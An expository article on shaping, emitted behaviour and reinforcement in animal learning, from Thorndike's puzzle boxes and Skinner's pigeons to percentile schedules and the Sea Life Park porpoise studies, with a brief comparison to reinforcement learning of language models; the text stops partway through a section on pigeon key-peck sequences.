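# Behavioral shaping, emitted behavior and instinctive drift in animal learning

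## Reinforcement acts on behavior that already occurs

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behavior change how often an animal produces it. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often, and eventually stops pressing if the food stops coming. Animal trainers and laboratory psychologists have used this effect to teach animals elaborate performances, and engineers use a related method, reinforcement learning, to train computer programs. In all these cases, a reward can only follow something the learner has done, so reward alone cannot produce an act that never occurs. Trainers get around this by *shaping*, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the act they want.

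Some animals learn a trick well, perform it for a while, and then gradually revert to the feeding habits of their species, even though these habits delay the food or prevent the animals from getting it. Psychologists call this *instinctive drift*. Shaping and instinctive drift both depend on the animal's *repertoire*, the set of behaviors it produces and the probability of each. The term also applies to a language model, which starts reinforcement learning with a very large repertoire learned from human text.

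### Thorndike's cats

The experiments behind the idea date from 1898, and Edward Thorndike's *Animal intelligence* (1911) reprints his original reports almost unaltered. Thorndike put hungry cats one at a time into small barred boxes with food in sight outside. In box A, a wire loop hung six inches above the floor at the front. A string ran from the loop over a pulley to the door's bolt, and when a cat pulled the loop, a weight drew the door open.

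A young cat in such a box tried to squeeze through every gap, bit the bars, pushed its paws through the openings and clawed at anything that moved, for eight or ten minutes at a stretch. Eventually a claw caught the loop by accident, and the cat got out and ate. Cat number 12 took 160 seconds to escape from box A the first time. Its next four escapes took 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds. From the thirteenth trial on it never took more than 14 seconds, and on the twenty-fourth it took 7. Thorndike thought that success "stamped in" the movement that led to it and that the useless movements gradually died out, and he saw no need to credit the cat with reasoning.

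Every cat that Thorndike tried in box A learned to escape, but five of the eight cats in box G failed. The door of G had an ordinary thumb latch 15 inches above the floor, and the latch fell back into place unless the cat also pushed the door outward. Thorndike argued that a cat learns an act only if instinct or earlier experience already leads it to perform that act in a box. How often it does so also matters. If the first few successes come forty seconds apart, their effects may add up, but if they come five minutes apart, the effect of one may nearly wear off before the next. Earlier successes also changed what the cats did in later boxes. A cat that had clawed its way out of A clawed more and squeezed less in the next box, which changed the behavior available for reinforcement there.

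The 1911 volume adds two new essays on the general laws of learning, in which Thorndike sets out the *law of effect*. An animal makes several responses to the same situation. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and so more likely to recur in it. If discomfort follows, the response becomes less likely to recur. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Without a separate test of satisfaction like this, the law would be circular, because whatever an animal came to do more often would count as satisfying for that reason alone. He also thought that timing mattered. If turning a button opened the door only after five hundred seconds, he expected that a cat would almost certainly never form the habit.

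### Emitted behavior and the terms of conditioning

Thorndike measured how long a cat took to escape from a box. B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who took up the problem in the 1930s, objected that this time depends on how many other things the cat happens to do in that box. He preferred to count how often an animal performs one act.

Skinner separated two sorts of behavior. A cinder in the eye *elicits* a blink, and the response reliably follows the stimulus. Much of what animals do has no such trigger. A pigeon raises its head now and then, and nobody can name a stimulus that always precedes the movement. Skinner called such behavior *emitted*, meaning that an observer cannot find a cause in the surroundings, not that there is none. In a line the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Science and Human Behavior*, Chapter 7, he explains that it makes no sense to speak of the probability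 of a response unless operant behavior is emitted. Fifty years later, in a passage the Foundation quotes from *Recent Issues*, Chapter 12, he revised the term, writing that an operant response was not emitted but "simply occurred". The correction is useful because "emitted" can suggest a store of finished acts waiting inside the animal, while the experiments require only that responses occur with measurable frequencies.

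An *operant* is a class of behavior that shares an effect. If a pigeon can close an electric circuit by striking a key, every movement that closes the circuit belongs to the same operant, no matter how hard the bird strikes or from which side. The *operant level* is how often such behavior occurs before any reinforcement. *A biologically plausible embodied model of action discovery* (Bolado-Gomez and Gurney, 2013) describes an example from Gancarz and colleagues, who let rats poke their snouts into two holes in a dark chamber for half an hour a day. For six days the pokes had no effect, and the rats used both holes about equally. For the next ten days a poke into one of the holes sometimes set off a flash of light, and the rats poked into that hole more than into the other. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, so a consequence need not be food to change behavior, although their preference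 grew for some days and then declined.

A *contingency* is the rule that ties a behavior to its consequence. Skinner's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) describes one in which a pigeon's peck at a key brings a tray of grain within reach for, say, four seconds. *Reinforcement* is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. For a hungry pigeon, a single delivery of grain right after a peck raises the rate of pecking. When the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate falls back to its original level or lower. This decline, called *extinction*, can take a very long time in a bird that has learned to work for rare rewards. One pigeon that had learned to peck 900 times for each delivery pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours after the food stopped. Extinction differs from instinctive drift, in which the trained behavior breaks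 down even though it would still earn food.

*Pavlovian conditioning* is learning that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov sounded a tone and then put food in a dog's mouth, and after enough pairings the tone alone made the dog salivate. The procedure attaches an existing response to a new signal. But the signal can also become a *conditioned reinforcer*, which rewards behavior because it has been paired with food. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) gives the example of a dog that has repeatedly heard a click before eating and will learn to do things whose only result is the click. Trainers rely heavily on conditioned reinforcers because a click can follow an act within a fraction of a second and food usually cannot.

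### Selection among variants

Biologists explain adaptation by variation and selection. Individuals differ, and the traits of those that leave more offspring become more common. Learning by consequences is similar. Behavior varies from moment to moment, and the forms that have favorable consequences become more frequent. Selection does not create the variants in either case. Skinner argued that the strength of an operant cannot begin at zero, because at least one response has to occur before a reinforcer can follow it.

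Some of Thorndike's contemporaries hoped to explain learning by repetition, without selection. On their view, an animal tries responses until one works, and whichever response it has made most often becomes habit. Thorndike replied with the example of an animal that has three responses, of which only the second works, and that repeats a failing response six times before changing to another. Over many trials, it will make the useless first response three times as often as the successful second, so repetition alone would make the wrong response habitual. If the animal nevertheless learns the successful response, the effect of that response must be the reason.

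Reinforcing existing behavior can, however, change which behavior is available to reinforce later. Skinner demonstrated this with a scale on the wall behind a pigeon. He chose a height that the bird's head seldom reached and opened the food tray whenever the head rose above it. The bird immediately began to raise its head above that line more often. It also began to reach higher lines, so he could raise the requirement. Within a minute or two, its head seldom dropped below the original line. Skinner had rewarded only movements that the bird made, but the whole range of movements had shifted upward, and shaping depends on this shift.

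The comparison with evolution fits variation less well. Mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, but an animal's behavior in a given situation is far from random, and a trainer selects from behavior already weighted toward what has helped the species. Thorndike argued that even a baby's movements are not random, and that a baby waves its legs for the same sort of reason that a chick pecks at a worm, because its inherited nature responds that way to that situation. Enquist and colleagues note that squirrels cannot open nuts from birth, but while learning they try only a few actions, such as rotating, biting and prying at the nut.

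### The cost of waiting

Suppose that an act has the same probability *p* of occurring at each opportunity, whatever happened at the last one. Write *E* for the average number of opportunities before it appears, counting the one on which it does. The animal always uses up one opportunity and, with probability 1 − *p*, is then back where it began, so

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

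If an act has a one in a thousand chance of occurring at each opportunity, it takes a thousand opportunities on average to appear. With one opportunity every ten seconds, that is nearly three hours, and there is a 37 percent chance that the act still has not appeared by then. If the chance is zero, the act never appears, however large the reward. Real animals may well take longer than calculated, because they tend to repeat a failed response several times before they try another.

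Sequences are far harder to get right by chance. If an animal makes *l* choices in a row, each among *m* equally likely options of which exactly one is right, its probability of making no mistakes is *m*^−*l*. With ten options and four steps, this is one chance in 10,000, so the first reward takes 10,000 attempts on average. Enquist and colleagues treat *m*^*l* attempts as a minimum for learning such a task from scratch because, whatever its learning mechanism, an animal must first find the reward by chance.

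Narrowing the options greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. An animal that considers five behaviors at each step instead of ten needs 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 attempts, a sixteenth of the earlier figure. Inherited predispositions narrow the options for the squirrel with its nut, but this helps only if the right act remains among them, because otherwise the squirrel would never perform it.

Learning a sequence of actions is even harder when an easier reward is available. Enquist and colleagues imagine an inexperienced predator that can catch small prey with one act but large prey only with a sequence. At first it has no preference. Hunting small prey brings a reward much sooner, so the predator does it more and more and gets less and less practice at hunting large prey. In this case, reinforcement reduces the variation in behavior that later learning would have needed.

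### How value passes back along a chain

Finding the reward once is not enough either. In a four-step sequence only the last act leads straight to food, and a rule that credits an act with nothing beyond its immediate result would strengthen only that act. Enquist and colleagues close the gap with conditioned reinforcement. In their model the animal moves between states, meaning situations that it can recognize. Each state *S* has a primary value *u*(*S*), which heredity fixes: positive for eating, slightly negative for states in which nothing happens. Each state also has a conditioned value *w*(*S*), which the animal learns, and each behavior *B* in a state has a learned value *v*(*S*→*B*). When the animal does *B* in state *S* and arrives in the next state *S*′, two values change:

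Δ*v*(*S*→*B*) = α [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*→*B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α [*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here α is a learning rate, which may differ between the two equations. The first equation moves the value of the act toward the total value of the state it led to. The second does the same for the value of the state the animal has just left, so a situation that regularly comes before something good gains value of its own.

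A small calculation shows the effect. The states are numbered 0 to 4, the food in state 4 has a value of 1, the other states carry no penalty, and α is 0.5. If the animal completes the sequence four times in a row, the conditioned values grow as follows.

| Successful run | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
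| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

After the first run, only the state next to the food has any value. On the second run, reaching that state rewards the act that led there, before any food appears. Value moves back one step per run and reaches the start on the fourth. In the full task, a mistake sends the animal back to the beginning and lowers the values, so progress is slower than in the table.

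A third equation turns values into choices:

Pr(*S*→*B*) = e^(β*v*(*S*→*B*)) / Σ e^(β*v*(*S*→*B*′)),

where the sum runs over every behavior *B*′ in the repertoire. The number β controls exploration. At zero the animal picks all behaviors equally often, and at a very high value it almost always picks the one with the highest learned value. The repertoire in that sum is complete from the outset. Learning moves probability from some behaviors to others, and nothing in the three equations adds a new one.

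In the model, a trainer can speed up learning by starting the animal one step from the food, letting it learn that step, then starting it two steps away, and so on. The animal then has to find only one act at a time, so learning time grows with *l* × *m* instead of *m*^*l*. For four steps and ten options, that means 40 instead of 10,000. Aisner and Terkel, cited by Enquist and colleagues, found something similar in black rats that eat pine seeds. The rats failed to learn how to strip a cone even in three months unless they got partly opened cones with exposed seeds, and even then some never mastered the whole sequence. Young rats raised by skilled mothers, including foster mothers, learned it consistently while stealing half-opened cones. This fits the model well, though a pup beside its mother can also learn in other ways, and the experiment does not rule them all out.

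### The two training stages of a language model

Reinforcement learning in computing drew partly on the psychology of animal learning, and the two learning equations had appeared in machine learning before Enquist and colleagues applied them extensively to animals. Language models are trained with reinforcement learning only after long pretraining.

In *pretraining*, a program goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible next token after any given text. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer, so the model has a repertoire in the sense used for animals. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then produces answers by sampling from those probabilities, a person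 or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final result, such as whether a sum is correct. The *base model* is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, whatever training it has already had.

The simplest version of the method treats each complete answer *y* as a separate option with its own adjustable strength, and converts strengths into probabilities by a rule like the third equation above. The average push on the strength of *y* in one round of training is then proportional to

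*p*(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − *r̄*],

where *p*(*y*) is the answer's present probability, *r*(*y*) its score and *r̄* the model's average score. The factor *p*(*y*) brings back the problem of the wait. An excellent answer that the model almost never produces gets almost no push, however high its score would be.

Pretraining greatly shortens the wait for a correct answer. Twenty tokens chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would match one particular answer with probability 10^−100. A model trained on many similar problems may produce a correct answer once in fifty attempts, and reward can then make that answer more likely. The formula treats answers as independent, but a real model's answers all depend on the same internal numbers. Rewarding one answer therefore also changes the probability of others, including some the model has never produced in training. Similarly, feeding a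 pigeon for raising its head to one height made it more likely to raise its head higher.

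## A pigeon taught to bowl: shaping by successive approximation

In 1943 Skinner was trying to build a missile that pigeons could steer. His *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960) describes the design, in which a lens projected an image of the target onto a plate, a pigeon pecked at the image, and the position of its pecks corrected the missile's course. The food company General Mills backed the project, and Skinner worked with two younger colleagues, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. They spent much of their time waiting for decisions from Washington, and one day they decided to teach a pigeon to bowl.

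The pigeon was supposed to swipe a wooden ball sideways with its beak and send it down a miniature alley toward some toy pins. The men put the ball on the floor of an experimental box and got ready to work the feeder at the first swipe. "But nothing happened," Skinner wrote in 1958, in a passage quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Scaffolding* (2005). They got tired of waiting and began to reward anything that looked slightly like a swipe. According to Karen Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, Skinner worked the feeder when the pigeon looked at the ball, then when it touched the ball, and then when it pecked harder. Within a few minutes the ball was bouncing off the walls of the box.

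Skinner was recalling a diversion, not an experiment, fifteen years later, so the "few minutes" are a rough figure. But the contrast between the two methods is clear. The pigeon already looked at the ball, whereas the full swipe had an operant level close to zero, so waiting for it meant relying on a lucky accident, as Thorndike's cats had to. Breland was so impressed that he gave up what Skinner called "a promising career in psychology" to train animals commercially (*Cumulative Record*, quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

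### What was new in 1943

Skinner had already described the principle in Chapter 8 of *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016). He called it the *differentiation* of a response, which means rewarding some forms of the response and not others until the rewarded forms predominate. He connected a rat's lever to a pendulum that swung further the harder the rat pressed. When the swing reached an adjustable contact, the rat got food. A typical rat pressed with a force equal to a weight of 35 to 40 grams. If Skinner set the contact at a force that a rat reached in about one press in ten, the rat very soon reached it in about one press in two. Some of these presses were stronger than necessary, so he could move the contact further out. One rat that weighed less than 200 grams ended up working at a requirement of 100 grams.

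He had also trained a rat to pull a string that released a marble, pick up the marble in its forepaws, carry it to a tube that stood two inches above the floor, and drop it in. He wrote that the rat's original repertoire contained none of these acts and that he had to build each through a series of approximations.

In all of this work, though, a machine delivered the food and determined when it arrived. Skinner had built the equipment and adjusted it as the animal behaved, but Gail Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), concluded that he had never shaped an animal by hand before the pigeon in the flour mill. In a 1937 paper, Skinner gave the impression that he had shaped lever pressing by hand. Some forty years later he admitted that he had not, but had been "sure it could be done".

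An automatic feeder can reward only actions that close its circuit, such as a press hard enough to move a pendulum. Skinner watched the pigeon and worked the switch himself, so he could reward acts that no device in his laboratory could detect, such as a glance at the ball, and he could change the requirement from one peck to the next. Peterson thinks the episode mattered to Skinner mainly because it changed how he thought about people, who constantly reinforce each other's behavior in this way.

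The feeder's noise mattered too. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect. A pigeon needs longer than that to leave the ball and reach the food, but it hears the feeder, whose sound is a conditioned reinforcer, while its beak is still near the ball. Skinner advised amateur trainers to use a toy clicker rather than a whistle because they would have to draw breath before blowing a whistle. According to Peterson, this article was the first in print to use the word "shaping" and the first to describe a clicker as a conditioned reinforcer.

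### The procedure

In shaping, the trainer observes what the animal does and how much its behavior varies, sets a requirement that some of its responses already meet, and rewards those responses. The whole range of behavior then shifts, as it did when Skinner fed a pigeon for raising its head. The trainer raises the requirement to match and repeats the cycle.

Skinner described how to shape a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer first sounds a clicker and tosses a bit of food, repeatedly, until the dog turns to the food as soon as it hears the click. This usually makes the dog beg, so the trainer then clicks only when it has turned away. If the dog just sits, the trainer rewards any movement. The trainer next rewards turns toward the cupboard, then steps toward it, then movements that bring the nose nearer to the handle. If the trainer waits too long for a step and the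 dog stops facing the cupboard, the trainer goes back to rewarding it for facing that way. Skinner thought that even a beginner would rarely need more than five minutes.

Peterson says Skinner was writing about dogs without ever having trained one this way, and the magazine *LOOK* tested him. It published photographs of the session in 1952. A writer named Joseph Roddy had brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up the wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to a wall and paired the photographer's flash with small cubes of beef to make it a conditioned reinforcer. He then set off the flash when Agnes raised her head to one stripe, and later to the next one up. After twenty minutes, she was leaping up the wall.

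Peterson considers this partly luck. Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, and Peterson doubts that every breed could have done the same in that time. Skinner had put the stripes there to help him judge heights, but they may also have given the dog something to jump at. The speed of the training therefore depended on Agnes's existing repertoire as well as on the method.

People also shape each other by accident. Skinner describes a busy mother who answers her child's loud requests but not the quiet ones. The child gets louder on average, the mother gets used to it, and she then responds only to requests that are louder still.

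### A worked example

In an idealized case, some measure of behavior, such as the height of a jump, follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures its spread, and about two-thirds of responses fall within one standard deviation of the mean. If the target is five standard deviations above the mean, the chance that a single response reaches it is about 3 in 10 million, so a trainer who waited for one would need 3.5 million responses on average.

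Now the trainer rewards the top 30 percent of responses. These are the ones more than 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. Their own average is the height of the bell curve at that cutoff divided by the share of responses above it:

0.348 / 0.30 = 1.16 standard deviations above the old mean.

Suppose the rewards move the animal's mean halfway there, or 0.58 standard deviations, and the spread stays the same. The trainer raises the cutoff by 0.58 and starts again. Since 5 / 0.58 = 8.6, the mean passes the target on the ninth step.

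| Steps completed | Mean of the behavior, in standard deviations | Chance that a response reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 1 in 270 |
| 6 | 3.48 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 4.64 | about 1 in 3 |
| 9 | 5.22 | nearly 3 in 5 |

The animal began with almost no chance of performing the final act, but at every step it earned a reward for about three responses in ten.

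A stricter cutoff moves the mean further at each step but makes rewards rarer. If each step takes ten rewards, rewarding the top 30 percent requires about 33 responses per step, or 300 over nine steps. Rewarding only the top 1 percent reduces the number of steps to four, but each takes 1,000 responses, for a total of 4,000. Rewarding the top 80 percent takes 29 steps and about 360 responses. Under these assumptions, rewarding the upper half requires the fewest responses, 260 over 13 steps. A very strict cutoff therefore adds far more responses than a somewhat lenient one. It also carries a risk that this calculation leaves out, which is that an animal that rarely gets food will stop responding.

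### Raising the requirement too fast or too slowly

Skinner's 1938 records show that risk. On the first day, he set the pendulum so that about half of one rat's presses earned food, and he raised the requirement as the rat improved, until it pressed with an average force of about 40 grams. The next day he required 60 grams. A few early presses were strong enough, but most earned nothing, and extinction set in. The force eventually declined, as it did in all his rats during extinction, and soon no press came near 60 grams. He lowered the requirement to 40 grams, one or two presses succeeded, and the stronger pressing came back. He could then gradually raise the requirement again.

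Even when he raised the required force carefully, at high requirements a rat would press hard and get food, press more weakly and fail, then press harder and get food again. Slightly more than half of the presses succeeded, and when the proportion fell much lower, the rat lost the training altogether.

Going too slowly causes a different problem. Skinner observed that a response tends to become more uniform if it keeps earning food. Each reward strengthens the form the animal has just used, and strengthens similar forms less, so the most common form gains the most. A rat that first happens to press the lever with its nose or teeth may go on doing so, which Skinner called a "fixation". He based this on incidental observations, not an experiment, and added that rats adjust quickly when the requirement changes. Staying too long at an intermediate stage therefore probably wastes time without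 doing lasting harm.

The narrowing could still stop progress, because each step in the worked example is proportional to the spread. If the spread shrank by a fifth at every step, the mean would move by 0.58 of the original standard deviation, then 0.46, then 0.37 and so on. However long the training lasted, the total would stay below 0.58 / 0.2 = 2.9 standard deviations, and the mean would never reach the target.

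Withholding some rewards can restore the variation. When food stops coming, a rat presses harder for a while before it gives up. Skinner had failed several times to make one rat press harder by raising the force required for food. He then rewarded every second press, regardless of its force. The line on his recorder grew steeper as the rat pressed harder. Its slope had never exceeded 15 degrees for this rat, but it reached 29 on the fourth day of the new arrangement. The unrewarded presses made the following ones stronger, and those earned food. A good trainer has to leave some responses unrewarded, but not so many that the animal stops.

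### Percentile schedules

Hand shaping depends on the trainer's judgment, so it is hard to repeat exactly. In 1973 the psychologist John Platt proposed *percentile schedules*, which use a rule to set the requirement for reinforcement. In *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994), Galbicka recommended them for use outside the laboratory because they standardize the procedure across learners and trainers while adapting to each learner's current behavior.

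The rule compares each new response with the animal's own recent ones. The trainer keeps a list of the last *m* responses, ranked from lowest to highest, and rewards the next response if it beats the one in position *k* from the bottom. If the behavior is not changing and each response is independent of the others, the next response is equally likely to fall into any of the *m* + 1 gaps below, between and above those on the list. Of these gaps, *m* + 1 − *k* lie above position *k*. The chance *w* of a reward is therefore

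*w* = (*m* + 1 − *k*) / (*m* + 1), which gives *k* = (*m* + 1)(1 − *w*).

To reward 30 percent of responses on the basis of the last nine, the trainer sets *k* = 10 × 0.7 = 7. Suppose that a rat's last nine presses, in order of strength, were 22, 25, 27, 30, 31, 34, 36, 38 and 41 grams. The next press earns food if it is stronger than the seventh-weakest, 36 grams. The new press then replaces the oldest one on the list. The requirement therefore rises and falls with the strength of the rat's recent presses, so Skinner's rat would not have faced a fixed 60 grams while its presses grew weaker.

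The formula doesn't assume that responses are normally distributed, but it does assume that they are independent, and real responses are not. Skinner's rats tended to press more weakly after food and harder after a failure, so the actual share of rewarded presses could differ from 30 percent. The rule also works only if responses can be ranked on a scale. Force can be measured directly, but someone has to decide that touching a ball counts for more than looking at it. Because the requirement falls when the animal gets worse and rises when it gets better, an animal that makes no progress earns about as many rewards as one that improves steadily.

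Other automatic rules can reward learners much less often. *K-Schedules Meet Precision Measurement* (2020), a paper on precision teaching, which builds up the speed of correct responses, warns that rewarding only a personal best leaves learners with very few rewards. A personal best has to beat every earlier response, so *k* equals *m* in the percentile formula. After 49 attempts, a learner who isn't improving has a 1 in 50 chance of setting a record on the next one.

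### Automatic shaping of laboratory rodents

Laboratories that train many rats and mice cannot have someone operate a switch all day, so they build the steps into a protocol or a program. Midgley, Lea and Kirby, for example, had a computer shape rats to deposit tokens. Most protocols use a few fixed stages. The rats in *The role of visual cortex acetylcholine in learning to discriminate* (2013) first ate sugar pellets from a food port and then learned to come when a pellet dropped. In the third stage they were given a lever, with a few pellets on top of it for the first few trials. A rat that failed to meet a stage's criterion and stopped working for food went back to the previous stage.

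Automated training may still require a person to reward the early approximations. In *Behavioral paradigm for the evaluation of stimulation-evoked somatosensory perception thresholds in rats* (2023), a green light marked the start of a trial, and a rat that poked its nose into a hole got a pellet automatically. Pokes in the first 150 milliseconds did not count, because the rat might have made them by accident. If a rat needed encouragement, the experimenters dispensed pellets by hand when it came near the hole. To pass, it had to earn more than 100 pellets in each of two consecutive one-hour sessions without this help. The experimenters excluded rats that did not do this within ten sessions, so the later results come only from rats for which shaping had worked.

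The program in *High-Throughput Automatic Training System for Odor-Based Learned Behaviors in Head-Fixed Mice* (2018) automates more of the trainer's job. A mouse whose head is held still smells two odors and must lick a water port during a one-second period that starts half a second after the second odor ends. If it misses five times within 30 trials, the program switches to teaching trials, in which the port moves toward the mouse and delivers water whether or not the mouse licks. This free water is a prompt, like the pellets on the lever, rather than a reward for an approximation. It gets the mouse to lick at the right moment, so that licking can then be rewarded with water.

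Researchers usually choose thresholds like "five misses in 30 trials" from experience. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) compared such rules on simulated learners. A learner had to perform a sequence of acts in the right order, and a teaching program set how many it had to get right to earn a reward, based only on whether each earlier attempt had succeeded. The obvious rule was to add one act whenever the learner succeeded often enough. This worked well when an untrained learner had a good chance of doing each new act correctly, but it failed abruptly when that chance fell below about 15 percent.

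The reason is that gains and losses in value both spread backward along a chain of acts. Suppose the learner has mastered five acts and the program now requires six. The learner performs the first five correctly, usually fails at the sixth and gets nothing. The fifth act loses value, then the fourth, and so on back to the first. If the sixth act is common enough, a few successes come in time to reverse the loss, but if it is rare, the learner forgets the earlier acts before discovering the new one.

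Tong and colleagues then used a much more elaborate program, which estimated what the learner had learned and simulated the effects of different choices before making one. It repeatedly went back to shorter sequences before moving on. From its choices they derived a simple rule: make the task harder when the success rate is high, leave it unchanged while the success rate is improving, and make it easier when the success rate is falling. The rule did about as well as the elaborate program and, on the harder problems, much better than four earlier methods. Skinner had given dog trainers similar advice in 1951. The 15 percent threshold comes from this simulation, and a live animal may have a different one. Engineers can also give a learning program extra "shaping rewards" for partial progress without interrupting it, but an animal often has to stop what it is doing to collect its food.

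### When shaping fails

Shaping needs a series of intermediate forms that the trainer can recognize and reward, so whether it is possible depends on what the trainer can observe as well as on the animal. A four-digit lock opens only for the right code, and a trainer who sees only whether it opens has nothing to reward before the first complete success. A trainer who can see which digits are right could reward them one by one. Thorndike's box G was hard for a similar reason. A cat got nothing for working the latch unless it also pushed the door, but a person watching could have opened the door for a paw on the latch and required the push later.

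An intermediate form can also interfere with the final one. Skinner taught rats to hold the lever down for longer and longer times. One advanced from two seconds to twelve in about a week and then, in steps of three seconds, to 27. Its presses split into long holds and bursts of very short presses, with few in between, rather than all getting longer together as the bell curve in the worked example would suggest. At 30 seconds, its behavior was badly disrupted. Skinner thought that every reward strengthened pressing as well as holding, and that a rat must let go to press again. In a small test with two rats trained to hold for eight seconds, he gave them some food beforehand to make them less hungry. The average number of presses that were too short fell from 26 to 13 in one rat and from 21 to 12 in the other. This fits his explanation, because a less hungry rat should be less inclined to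 start a new press, but he considered the test only suggestive.

Finally, behavior may vary too little in the direction the trainer wants. Skinner tried to teach rats to press a lever more weakly than a given force. Ordinary presses were already only slightly stronger than the minimum needed to move the lever, so there were hardly any weaker ones to select. He then trained rats to press hard first, so that they would have room to press more weakly, but when he stopped rewarding the strong presses, the rats pressed even harder. Weak presses appeared only after long extinction, and rewarding one made the next a little stronger, so he had to start again.

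## A porpoise rewarded for doing something new

When behavior varies too little, as it did when Skinner tried to train animals to press a lever lightly, a trainer needs a way to get more variation. In the 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, increased variation by giving a porpoise fish only for acts that had never earned fish before.

According to Pryor and Chase's *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (2014), trainers came upon the idea of rewarding new behavior by accident. They wanted to show audiences how the training of a new trick begins, so they blew a whistle when a rough-toothed dolphin named Malia did something suitable, and then gave her a fish. Each of the four daily shows needed a new act, and Malia soon produced one that nobody had planned. She swam fast, rolled onto her back, lifted her tail into the air and coasted across the tank. Over the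 next few weeks she leapt upside down, swam in a corkscrew and drew long curves in the silt on the bottom with her dorsal fin. Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote Pryor's later statement of the rule Malia had to learn: "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable".

Gregory Bateson, who worked at the research institute next door, thought Malia had learned something more general than a set of tricks. Guddemi (2023) explains that Bateson considered this an example of "deutero-learning", a higher order of learning that concerns the situation rather than a single response. On this view, Malia had learned that the trainer wanted something new. Bateson brought her to the attention of the US Office of Naval Research, and a research grant paid for the work to be repeated with a second animal.

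### Hou's training

The second animal was Hou, a young female with no experience of experiments. Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly published the results in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*. (Sea Life Park's scientific adviser preferred to call all small dolphins porpoises.) The researchers planned to reward one new type of act in each session. A movement qualified if it was "not part of the normal swimming action of the animal", and the trainer had to decide this during the movement so that the whistle would coincide with it. A second observer watched from above the water and a third through the glass wall of the tank. All three wore headsets, and a single tape recorded their comments and the whistle. The team then transcribed each session in 15-second intervals.

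Early in the training, Hou had earned fish for porpoising, which means leaping smoothly out of the water and back in. When porpoising no longer earned her fish, she leapt in front of the trainer, entered the water upside down, righted herself, swam in a large circle and came back to leap again. She did this 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. Then she stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet, and the trainer rewarded her for it.

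The trainers could not keep to their plan, because Hou tended to lapse into circling without fish, and they sometimes had to reward old acts to keep her working. On the sixteenth day, her behavior suddenly changed. As soon as the trainer appeared, she began making twisting leaps and landing on her belly and back. She also began to somersault in midair, which she did 44 times, mixed with acts that had earned fish earlier and three more that the observers had not seen before: an upside-down tail slap, a sideswipe with the tail and a spin in the air. The training ended after 33 sessions, when her movements had become so complex that the trainers had difficulty telling them apart and describing them.

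"New" could mean two things in this experiment. Hou's acts were new in her sessions but normal for her species, while Malia did things that these trainers had never seen in any dolphin. Both judgments depended on what the trainers had seen and could remember. Epstein (1986), in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into Behavioral Laboratory*, argues that creativity is always a judgment of this kind, made by a community about behavior, and that it differs between communities. Later dolphin trainers have used stricter criteria. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* describes tests in which a sequence of acts did not count as new if it began with one the dolphin had already produced.

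### Novelty or extinction

Many psychologists took the porpoise study as proof that a trainer can reinforce novelty itself. If so, doing something new is an operant, just as pressing a lever is, and rewarding Hou with fish made it more frequent. The difficulty is that lever presses look much alike and a device can detect them, whereas an act is new only by comparison with earlier acts and is no longer new once it has been rewarded.

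The alternative explanation needs only two effects, both of which Skinner had noticed in his rats: steady reward makes behavior more uniform, and withholding reward restores variation. In 1951 Antonitis let rats earn food by poking their noses anywhere along a slot half a meter long. With regular food, each rat settled on one or a few places, and when the food stopped, its pokes spread out again. Holth, in *Variability as an Operant?*, cites an experiment in which Iversen's rats triggered a camera every time they moved a pole. The photographs showed remarkably uniform postures while moving the pole earned rewards, but the postures very quickly became varied after the rewards stopped.

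Hou's training alternated between these two conditions. Fish strengthened an act, then the rule ended the reward for it, and Hou's behavior varied, which gave the trainer something else to reward. This explanation fits well with her bringing her head to the edge of the pool after 25 unrewarded circuits. It also fits the 44 flips, since an animal that had learned only to do something different would have no reason to repeat one movement so often. Holth (2012) reexamined the original paper in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* and concluded that it does not clearly show direct reinforcement of novelty. The sudden change on the sixteenth day is easier to explain if Hou had grasped the rule, but a study of one animal without a comparison condition cannot settle whether she had.

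### Eight pecks on two keys

A pigeon's key pecks are much easier to measure than a dolphin's behavior in a tank. Barry Schwartz tried to teach pigeons to vary a sequence of eight pecks on a left and a right key. Each sequence had to differ from the previous one and contain exactly four pecks on each key. The pigeons earned food on only 36 percent of trials, and Schwartz concluded that reinforcement could not produce variation.

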